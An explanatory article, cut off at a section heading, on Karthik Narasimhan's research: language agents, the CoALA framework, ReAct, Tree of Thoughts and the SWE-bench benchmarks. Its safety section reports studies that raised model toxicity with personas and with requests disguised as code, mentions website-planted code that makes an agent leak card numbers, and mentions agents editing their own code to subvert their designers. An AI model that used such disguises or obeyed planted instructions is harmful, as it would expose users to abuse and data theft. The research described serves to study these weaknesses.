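# Karthik Narasimhan on language agents and how to measure them

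## Karthik Narasimhan's career and stated views on language agents

Karthik Narasimhan is an associate professor of computer science at Princeton University who works on language agents, which are programs that use a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions. With students and colleagues, Narasimhan has developed some of the best-known methods for building these agents (ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, SWE-agent) and some widely used tests of them (SWE-bench, τ-bench). Students led most of the resulting papers, so the claims in them belong to all the coauthors.

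Narasimhan's early research combined natural language processing with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial, error and reward. The aim, according to the *Speaker bios* for a Princeton workshop on AI agents, is to build agents that learn both from experience ("doing things") and from human knowledge ("reading about things"). According to Princeton University's profile, Narasimhan completed a doctorate at MIT in 2017 with Regina Barzilay as adviser, spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting research scientist and joined Princeton in 2018. The year at OpenAI led to the first GPT paper. In *Karthik Narasimhan*, a short biography for the data company Snorkel AI, Narasimhan credits that paper with the idea of solving language tasks by predicting the next piece of text. CALM, a system that Yao, Narasimhan and colleagues published in 2020, combined the two fields. A language model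 proposed moves in text adventure games, and a reinforcement learner ranked them using each game's rewards.

Narasimhan also became head of research at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents and where τ-bench originated, but most likely left the post in 2025. Narasimhan dates it 2023–25 in the Snorkel biography. Narasimhan's homepage still listed the title in December 2025, next to a note of a sabbatical from Princeton, and Sierra's author page still listed it in August 2026. The biography is probably more reliable, because someone had to enter the end date, while the web pages may not have been updated.

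### The basic terms

Suppose a traveller writes to an airline to move a Friday flight to Sunday.

A language model is a system trained to predict text. Given the traveller's message, it can write a courteous reply, even one confirming a change that nobody has made. A language agent uses the model to choose an action, carries it out in the airline's booking system, reads the result and continues until the job is done. The action is usually a tool call (or function call), a structured request for outside software to find a booking, list Sunday's flights or move the passenger to the 10:15, for example. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, runs the request, passes back the result and keeps the loop going.

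To compare two such agents, the airline could build a benchmark by collecting a hundred requests and choosing a scoring rule, such as whether the database holds the right booking at the end. Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which measures capability, or whether the agent can do the task at all. Reliability is whether it does the same task correctly every time. An agent that makes the Sunday change correctly in eight attempts out of ten is capable of the task, but it is hardly reliable enough to serve customers unsupervised.

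### The 2024 Brussels talk

Narasimhan presented a general view of the field at the Open AGI Summit in Brussels in July 2024. The account below relies on a listener's notes, posted to the summit's forum as *Karthik Narasimhan* (2024), so the wording may not be his own.

In the talk, Narasimhan defined a language agent more broadly than the definition above, as anything that can understand and generate language and can also act. He counted programming languages and mathematics as language, and humans as language agents. The breadth matters because the talk was mainly about interaction among many agents. People built societies by talking to one another, and Narasimhan expected software agents to do the same in the near term, using language both to coordinate in real time and to learn about the world by reading and listening. This would require agents that others can depend on, but he showed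 τ-bench results in which even the best models' scores fell quickly when the same scenario was run several times.

In the talk, Narasimhan named three challenges for people who build agents. One was evaluation, because he doubted that static datasets could show how an agent will perform in a changing, real setting. Another was the lack of principled frameworks for designing agents. The last was trustworthiness and safety, because agents are more powerful and dynamic than models that answer only once.

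Princeton NLP's *Language Agents* (2026), the spring 2026 slides for Princeton's natural language processing course, repeats all three challenges and adds that a good evaluation should be realistic, reproducible, measurable, scalable and easy to use. The slides don't name a lecturer, so they count as the course's position rather than a personal statement. The evaluation requirements can conflict. For example, a live conversation with a customer is realistic but hard to reproduce, and much of the benchmark work in the later sections tries to achieve both.

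### CoALA, a framework for describing agents

For the second challenge, the talk recommended CoALA, a framework that Narasimhan helped write. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, which proposed the framework, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) observed that every research group described its agents in its own vocabulary, which made the agents hard to compare. CoALA describes any language agent by its memory, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing among them.

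The idea comes from older AI. A production system is a set of rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace". From the 1970s on, researchers built such rules into cognitive architectures, programs with a memory and a decision cycle that imitated human thinking. Soar, the standard example, checks its rules against the current situation, ranks the possible actions and carries out the best. These programs needed many handwritten rules and worked only where logic could describe the world. Sumers and colleagues point out that a language model does a similar job without handwritten rules. A rule in a production system turns a string X into X followed by Y. A language model, given X, assigns a probability P(Y|X) to every possible continuation Y and samples one. It is, in effect, a very large probabilistic production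 system whose rules nobody can read. If so, the controls that engineers used for production systems might also suit language models.

CoALA divides memory into four kinds. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the present step, such as the customer's last message and the current goal. Episodic memory stores past experience, and semantic memory stores facts. Procedural memory is the agent's know-how, which is held in the language model's weights and the scaffold's code.

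Actions are external or internal. External actions, which the paper calls grounding, affect the outside world, for example by sending a message, calling a booking system, or moving a robot arm. Internal actions work on memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning uses the language model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

The decision procedure is a loop in which the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, selects and executes one, and then observes the result. Most agents in 2023 used little of this procedure. ReAct reasons once and then acts, without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects among several lines of reasoning, but its only external action is submitting an answer.

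The paper's worked example is a shopping assistant. It needs semantic memory for the catalogue of items on sale and episodic memory for each customer's past purchases. It should be able to write new conversations to episodic memory, but only read the catalogue and its own code. Before it shows search results, a separate reasoning step can check whether they match what the customer wants.

That division of permissions also matters for safety. Sumers and colleagues regard writing to procedural memory as much riskier than writing to the other memory stores, because an agent that edits its own code can introduce bugs or "subvert its designers' intentions". External actions also carry risks, such as a command that deletes files. They suggest giving an agent the smallest set of actions that will do the job, and considering the worst that each set would permit. The airline's agent, for example,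 would be able to change a booking but not the refund rules.

The support for the CoALA framework is mostly that five quite different systems, from a kitchen robot to a simulated village, fit easily into one table. The paper contains no experiment that compares agents designed with CoALA against agents designed without it. One component has firmer evidence. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves the skills it has programmed in a library for later use, did worse when its developers removed the library.

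"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" also raises an objection to its own scheme, CoALA. A future model might keep its whole history in a very long prompt and simulate each option internally, or even choose well with no visible reasoning, which would make most of the separate modules unnecessary. The paper considers this unlikely in the near term and argues that CoALA could still guide researchers looking for the same functions inside the network. That reply defends CoALA's vocabulary better than its engineering advice. The objection does less to weaken the advice on permissions, because a stronger model with write access to its own code is a larger risk, whatever form its memory takes.

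### Safety and trustworthiness

Narasimhan discusses risk at greatest length in *Language Agents in the Digital World*, an essay written with Yao (Yao and Narasimhan, 2023). They expected automation to arrive in steps, beginning with tedious digital work such as form-filling, customer support and bug-fixing, then moving to work that involves collaborating with people, and ending with creative and scientific work. They saw no fundamental barrier to the first step, but thought agents still lacked human-level reliability and safety.

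The essay discusses four risks. Agents act directly and fast, so a small mistake can delete files or make transactions before anyone notices. Criminals can use agents for hacking and phishing, or plant malicious code on a website so that a harmless agent visiting it gives away a credit card number. Some jobs will disappear, although the authors expected others to replace them, with people overseeing teams of agents. Finally, autonomous agents are a step towards systems with human-level abilities across many domains, which "could result in an existential risk for the human race", especially if people give such systems real controls.

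Yao and Narasimhan proposed addressing agents' mistakes with human supervision during a gradual rollout, formal guarantees about worst-case behaviour, and written principles for the agent to follow. They wanted law as well as engineering to address misuse, and cited OpenAI's proposal to license very large models as one example. They proposed education and retraining to address the effects on jobs. On existential risk, they called for a better understanding of how the models work inside and for oversight that can keep pace, possibly with agents monitoring other agents. They called these debates "hardly settled" and gave no probabilities or dates. Their discussion of existential risk is the least developed, because they named research directions without indicating what result would make deployment acceptable.

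Princeton NLP still listed the same four risks in the 2026 course slides, citing the essay, and added that an agent's hallucinations can lead to deleted emails or emptied bank accounts. A brief search found no statement by Narasimhan from 2025 or 2026 on agent risk, regulation, timelines or extreme risk, but this doesn't show what Narasimhan now thinks about them.

The experimental work on safety examines, more narrowly, how easily a model can be made to produce offensive language despite being trained not to. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested the version of ChatGPT available to developers in March 2023. They used the system setting, an instruction that holds for a whole conversation, to make the model speak as one of 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a bad person". They then asked it about countries,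 religions, professions and other subjects, or had it complete sentences, and collected over half a million outputs. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated each output's toxicity from 0 to 1.

With no persona, the model's average score on the questions was 0.11. It scored 0.06 as "a good person" and 0.62 as "a bad person", the latter close to the maximum sixfold increase the paper reports. Dictator personas averaged 0.40 and businessperson personas 0.15. When the researchers asked for something toxic, the model complied 13% of the time with no persona and 96% of the time as "a bad person".

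The largest numbers need some care because the main analysis used requests such as "Say something bad about" a given group and kept the worst of five answers. A model told to be nasty and asked for something nasty is failing to refuse rather than volunteering abuse. The neutral request "Say something about" is more informative. Answers to it averaged 0.17 across the personas, yet more than 8% scored above 0.5. Deshpande and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had only patched the problem. They called for public specification sheets for language models, like those that list a transistor's maximum current. The scores describe a model from early 2023 and are now out of date.

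Two years later, several of the same researchers tried a different way of disguising requests. In *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) rewrote a plain request to make a sentence more toxic as a call to a function named make_more_toxic, with the sentence inside the brackets. This changes the form of the request but leaves its intent obvious. They gave seven models 2,000 text snippets, spread evenly from harmless to highly toxic, and kept the most toxic of five outputs for each snippet. In a further test, they fed that output back in for fifteen rounds. The average toxicity scores were as follows.

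| Model | Plain instruction | Code, one round | Code, fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| WizardLM 2 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The paper's headline result is that GPT-4 Turbo's toxicity score rose 16.5-fold, from 0.04 to 0.66 after fifteen rounds. Narayan and colleagues report only one score for plain instructions and don't say how many rounds it covers, so the fifteen-round scores may mix the effect of code with the effect of repetition. The one-round scores are the safer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo's score still rises about thirteenfold, and WizardLM 2 and both DeepSeek models become clearly worse, but Mixtral barely changes and Llama 3 doesn't change. GPT-3.5's average falls,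 although the share of its outputs scoring above 0.5 grows from 78% to 94%. After fifteen rounds, the average increase across all seven models is roughly 300%, but without GPT-4 Turbo it is about 64%.

The remaining result is sound and fairly specific. GPT-4 Turbo looked by far the safest of the seven models when the request came in ordinary English, but most of that advantage vanished when the same request came as code. Its safety training had evidently not covered the new form. The exact wording of the function made little difference in the tests on GPT-3.5, and the effect also appeared in Hindi and Indonesian. The researchers note that the study covers only one kind of harm in short snippets, with one automatic scorer.

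Both studies tested models that wrote text but took no actions, so the results are only indirectly relevant to agents. The 2025 paper suggests that agents reading each other's output could create a feedback loop of rising toxicity, but its experiment fed a single model its own output.

Narasimhan was one of six organisers of *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports a project of his to build benchmarks and metrics for the reliability and consistency of software-engineering agents. The project looks in particular for potential catastrophic failures. It follows the example of ToolEmu, a 2023 test in which a language model imitates the tools an agent uses, so that researchers can watch the agent make a dangerous mistake without risking real files or money.

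## ReAct and Tree of Thoughts: making a language model reason and act

In 2022 researchers had two separate ways to make a language model do more than answer directly. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced that year. It gives the model a few worked examples that show the intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. Those steps draw only on what the model learned in training, and a fact it invents early on carries through to the answer. The other way was to have the model produce actions, such as web searches or moves in a game, with little or no written reasoning in between. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two methods.

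### How ReAct works

At each step, an agent has a context, a record of everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a fixed set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action from L is called a "thought". It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, so the model can use it to choose the next action. Yao and colleagues didn't retrain the model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, for their main tests. Before each new task, they gave it a few example solutions that people had written as sequences of thoughts, actions and observations, and it continued in the same format.

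One of the handwritten examples concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question is how high the land is in the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The agent can search for a Wikipedia page and read its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

In its first thought, the agent plans to find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. A search returns a definition that doesn't mention the eastern sector. The agent notes this in its second thought and looks up "eastern sector", which returns a sentence naming the High Plains. It turns to elevation in its third thought, but a search for "High Plains" shows that two regions have that name. In its fourth thought, it picks the one in the United States. The next search gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the agent submits that answer.

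With reasoning alone, the model would have to remember both where the eastern sector leads and how high the High Plains are, and nothing would correct a false memory. With actions alone, it could fetch the right pages but would have no written note that an elevation was still missing, so it might choose the wrong region or stop at "High Plains". Yao and colleagues found that both approaches failed on a question about the size of a hotel that had since expanded. Chain-of-thought prompting produced an invented answer, and the action-only agent failed despite having web access. ReAct found the current figure, although the benchmark's stored answer was out of date.

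### ReAct's results

Yao and colleagues used four benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding a pan and cleaning it. In WebShop, the agent must buy a product that fits a customer's description from a simulated shop with 1.18 million items. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method got right.

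| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 (best of 6 prompts) | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 57 (average), 71 (best of 6) | 40.0 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it fails | 35.1 | 62.0 | – | – |
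| Majority vote, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 | – | – |
| System trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 (best of 8 runs) | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than both chain-of-thought prompting and prompting for a direct answer. To find out why, the researchers read 200 solutions, 50 right and 50 wrong from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought. Hallucination accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, often by repeating the same thought and action in a loop, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. Useless search results caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. For both methods, most of the remaining answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key.

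ReAct was therefore more accurate about facts but less flexible in its reasoning, which explains why methods combining it with chain-of-thought did best. One switched from ReAct to a majority vote among chain-of-thought answers when ReAct ran out of steps, and the other switched to ReAct when fewer than half of those answers agreed. Both were still far behind systems trained for the two tasks.

The gains were clearer on tasks that consisted of acting. The paper's headline result on ALFWorld is a 34-point lead over a trained system, but that compares the best of ReAct's six prompts with the best of the other system's eight runs. ReAct's average of 57% is a better guide to what users could expect. Its advantage over acting alone is better supported, since its worst prompt scored 48% and the best action-only prompt scored 45%. On WebShop, ReAct led by about 10 points, but human experts succeeded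 59.6% of the time.

On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods with the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. After the researchers trained these models on 3,000 correct solutions produced with ReAct, ReAct became the best of the four. The trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter version.

### Whether the thoughts matter

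Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the gains came from reasoning at all. In ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues had always matched the examples to the task, so an agent that had to heat something had just read two solutions to heating tasks. Perhaps it was mostly imitating them. Verma and colleagues kept the game and changed the examples, with these success rates (in percent):

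| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

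All three OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came in one block before the first action, which counts against the idea that reasoning and acting must alternate. The placebo, a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task, hardly changed the GPT-3.5 scores. The models almost never succeeded when the examples came from a different chore, although the chores share most of their actions. In another test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving and copying similar solutions.

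The drop in performance with mismatched examples is their most convincing result, because it is very large and occurs in all four models. The original scores also suggest that ReAct is brittle. With the best set of ReAct prompts, GPT-3 scored 78% on ALFWorld in Yao and colleagues' tests, while the newer models in the table scored only 23% to 57%.

But similarity to the examples can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone, because Yao and colleagues gave the action-only agent the same examples with the thoughts deleted. Both agents had equally similar solutions to copy, and ReAct did better with all six prompts. Verma and colleagues' tables include no action-only agent, so they don't measure how much the thoughts add. Moving the thoughts to the start changes only their position, so the placebo is a more direct test of whether their content matters. The results were mixed. GPT-4 rose from 14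 successes in 60 games to 22, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 34 to 18.

A month later, Narasimhan's own team published more evidence, though not in reply to Verma and colleagues. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents that serve simulated customers, without giving them worked examples. Agents that wrote a thought before each action still consistently beat agents that wrote only the action. The objection therefore holds only in part. Alternating thoughts with actions isn't essential, at least in ALFWorld, and a ReAct prompt written for one task may fail on a similar one, but written reasoning does seem to help an agent act.

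### Tree of Thoughts

Chain-of-thought and ReAct both follow a single line of reasoning, so a bad first step can ruin everything after it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has the model explore several lines instead. It treats a problem as a tree in which each node is a partial solution, consisting of the problem and the thoughts so far. A program prompts the model to propose several next thoughts, then to rate the resulting partial solutions.

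The program can then search in two ways. In breadth-first search, it keeps only the best few partial solutions at each level. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising one until the model rates it hopeless, then backs up to the previous fork. Researchers have used tree search since the 1950s, but usually either programmers wrote the rule for rating positions, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or the system learned it, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Tree of Thoughts asks a language model for the ratings, without training it further.

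The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model might propose these first steps, among others:

- 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13
- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10

The model rates each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and the program keeps the five best candidates. The first option fails because 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24. From the second, the model might propose 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10, or 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. 8 and 10 can't make 24, but 4 × 6 = 24, so the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The ratings don't have to be perfect, because a good candidate only has to stay in the top five.

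On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. It solved 45% when the program kept only one candidate at each step. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after the first step. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) also reports that chain-of-thought prompting did much worse than tree search on the same puzzles.

Comparing 4% with 74% exaggerates the benefit of search, because Tree of Thoughts uses much more computing. It generates about 5,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, while a chain-of-thought attempt generates about 67. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the work at about 70 partial solutions per puzzle, with four model calls for each. When Yao and colleagues gave chain-of-thought 100 attempts per puzzle and counted a success if any was right,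 it solved 49%, using 6,700 tokens per puzzle. The fairer comparison is 49% with 74%, at a cost of $0.47 and $0.74 per puzzle. Across tasks, they estimated that Tree of Thoughts could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as chain-of-thought.

Tree of Thoughts used depth-first search on small crosswords with five words across and five down. It got 60% of the words right, against 15.6% for chain-of-thought, and fully solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got only 20% right. Its weakness was the rating step, where GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct but obsolete word such as "agend", causing the program to abandon a branch that contained the solution.

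Yao and colleagues chose these tasks because GPT-4 did poorly on them, and the benefit was much smaller on ordinary tasks. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 86% with chain-of-thought to 90% with Tree of Thoughts. The method also depended on a capable model, since GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles with it. Proposing good steps was harder than rating them. With GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, the method solved 64% of the puzzles, but with the roles reversed it solved 31%.

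### What became of both ideas by 2026

The text format was the first part of ReAct to decline in use. A ReAct agent writes its action as ordinary text, which the scaffold must interpret. By 2024, most leading models had built-in function calling as an alternative. In the τ-bench experiments, function calling consistently beat ReAct with the best models. Sierra's announcement of the benchmark, *τ-Bench*, reports that ReAct gave no significant improvement over function calling for 11 of the 12 models. The team ran the twelfth, Llama 3 70B, with ReAct because it lacked built-in function calling.

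The same team tried to restore the thoughts by adding a "think" function, but scores didn't improve. They suggested that developers hadn't trained most of the models to reason that way. In March 2025, Anthropic's *The "think" tool* reported a better result with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing itself. The model writes a thought and the scaffold adds it to the log, which is almost exactly how Yao and colleagues defined a thought in ReAct.

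On τ-bench's airline tasks, Anthropic found that the tool and a tailored prompt together raised the success rate from 37% to 57%. The tool helped much less without the prompt, which contained examples of how to reason about airline requests. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note recommending the model's built-in extended thinking over the tool in most cases.

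By 2026 developers no longer had to prompt for ReAct's pattern, at least with the leading models. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* describes Claude reasoning about each tool result before its next action. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, this happens automatically and the model decides when it needs to reason, much as ReAct let the model choose when to write a thought in ALFWorld. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes the original format of thoughts, actions and observations under the name ReAct.

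Users have lost some of ReAct's openness, however. Yao and colleagues valued the written thoughts partly because people could inspect and correct them. In one ALFWorld game, a failing agent succeeded after a person edited two of its thoughts, one of which contained a hallucination. In Codex, the scaffold receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version to send back with the next request. A user can check every command the agent runs but can't read or edit the full reasoning behind it.

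Tree of Thoughts has had a less direct influence on agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues left it out of the τ-bench experiments because it might be too slow for a waiting customer. Researchers still use it, and *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) includes a new implementation for the Game of 24. Models may also now do some of the search in their own reasoning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) instructs models in thinking mode to list candidates, check them and stop once they have an answer. This resembles Tree of Thoughts without the outside program, but the instruction doesn't show that models search systematically or that developers took the idea from Tree of Thoughts. Users still have to balance thoroughness against computation. In Tree of Thoughts they chose how many candidates to keep, and with Claude they set an effort level that influences how often and how deeply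 the model reasons.

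## SWE-bench and SWE-agent: testing agents on real software problems

In 2023 most tests of code-writing models asked for a self-contained piece of code a few lines long. Working programmers more often have to find and fix a fault in a large body of code that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from that kind of work. Narasimhan was one of seven authors on that paper and one of seven on its 2024 follow-up, SWE-agent, a scaffold for attempting the tasks.

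### How SWE-bench works

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes a report called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

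The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. It doesn't see the tests. A patch succeeds only if the tests that failed before the patch now pass and the tests of existing features, typically about 50, still pass. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines.

One task concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx formatted the section "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The human fix checks the setting before choosing the format. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for these tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. That might have satisfied the user, but one of the tests turns the setting off and compares the resulting page with the correct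 one, so the patch failed and received no credit.

Claude 2 did best in the first tests, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The code was too long for the models to read, so a keyword search chose which files to show them. The models had one chance to write each patch and couldn't run any code. In almost half of the tasks, a typical search found none of the files that needed changing. Even when the researchers supplied exactly those files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

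### SWE-agent

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets the model look around the project, run code and correct its mistakes. As in ReAct, the model writes a thought and a command at each step. The paper's main claim is that the interface matters. Human programmers work faster with a good code editor, and a language model might also benefit from an interface that accounts for its weaknesses.

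Yang and colleagues found that models worked poorly with the obvious interface, the Linux shell, where users type text commands. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it often gives no response after an edit. A careless search can also return pages of irrelevant text, which distracts the model and costs money.

SWE-agent adds a few simple commands to the shell. A search returns at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the agent has to narrow its search. The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of those lines and displays the result. If the edit would break the syntax, a checker rejects it and shows the agent the error. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each, so old output doesn't fill the context.

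To see which choices mattered, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time and tested each change with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
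| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| All old outputs kept | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |

The search result best illustrates their claim. Many text editors made for people show one match at a time, but giving the agent this kind of search worked worse than giving it no search commands, because it tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or room in its context window. Some of the other differences could be chance, since three percentage points is only nine tasks, but the effects of the edit command and of showing the whole file are harder to dismiss.

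With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. On Lite, it solved 18.0%, while an agent that had only the shell solved 11.0% at a similar cost. The paper also reports a lead of 10.7 points, but over a shell agent that had no worked example, so the 7-point lead is the fairer comparison.

Even with a better interface, about half of the agent's failures on Lite came from patches that were wrong or too narrow, and another 23% came from a series of failed edits. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much.

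### A score belongs to a model and its scaffold

When each model wrote a patch from retrieved files, Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.8% of the full benchmark and GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.3%. With SWE-agent, the ranking reversed, with GPT-4 Turbo at 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus at 10.5%, perhaps because the team had developed the interface with GPT-4 Turbo. One model's scores can vary much more than this depending on the scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite range from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR.

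A leaderboard that lists only model names can therefore mislead, and fair comparisons are uncommon. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined nine agent benchmarks. On only two of them had earlier researchers run at least four of the models under study with the same scaffold. SWE-bench now has a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing language models directly, alongside the main one, which mixes all kinds of systems. (Bash is a common Linux shell.)

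The choice of scaffold may matter less for the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 83% with mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold from the SWE-agent project, and 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex. But this is only one model on one benchmark, and how well a scaffold is engineered still affects results. Anthropic had dropped its previous scaffold because it caused 2.7 times as many timeouts.

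### SWE-bench Verified and the rise in scores

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full benchmark, but some of the remaining tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, someone had reported that a function ignored its "copy" option and asked whether this was a mistake. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning worded exactly like the one in the human fix, but the developers had settled on that wording in a discussion the model couldn't see.

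OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore had 93 programmers check 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. They discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68% of the sample. The most common problem, affecting 61% of the sample, was that the tests might reject a valid solution. They released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. The new set was somewhat easier, with fewer than a tenth of its tasks likely to take a programmer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing the unfair tasks made a difference too.

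Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. The top score was 80.9% in early 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June. *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) gives the latest figure, 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

Developers now disagree about whether to report SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI stopped in February 2026, explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and urged others to stop too. Anthropic kept reporting them, although its June comparison has no Verified score for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, which tracks independent runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores are also so close to 100% that they can't separate the best models.

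### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's decision followed an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue didn't request. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

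The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. OpenAI described these as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable person or model. If they were all impossible, no score could exceed about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it passed at least roughly 60 of them. Some of the tests may be less unfair than the engineers thought, and a strong model may guess what a project's developers would have done. Alternatively, the model may have seen the answers.

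The audit provided little evidence about the opposite fault, tests that accept a wrong fix, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and o3 would usually pass tests that lenient.

### Answers in the training data

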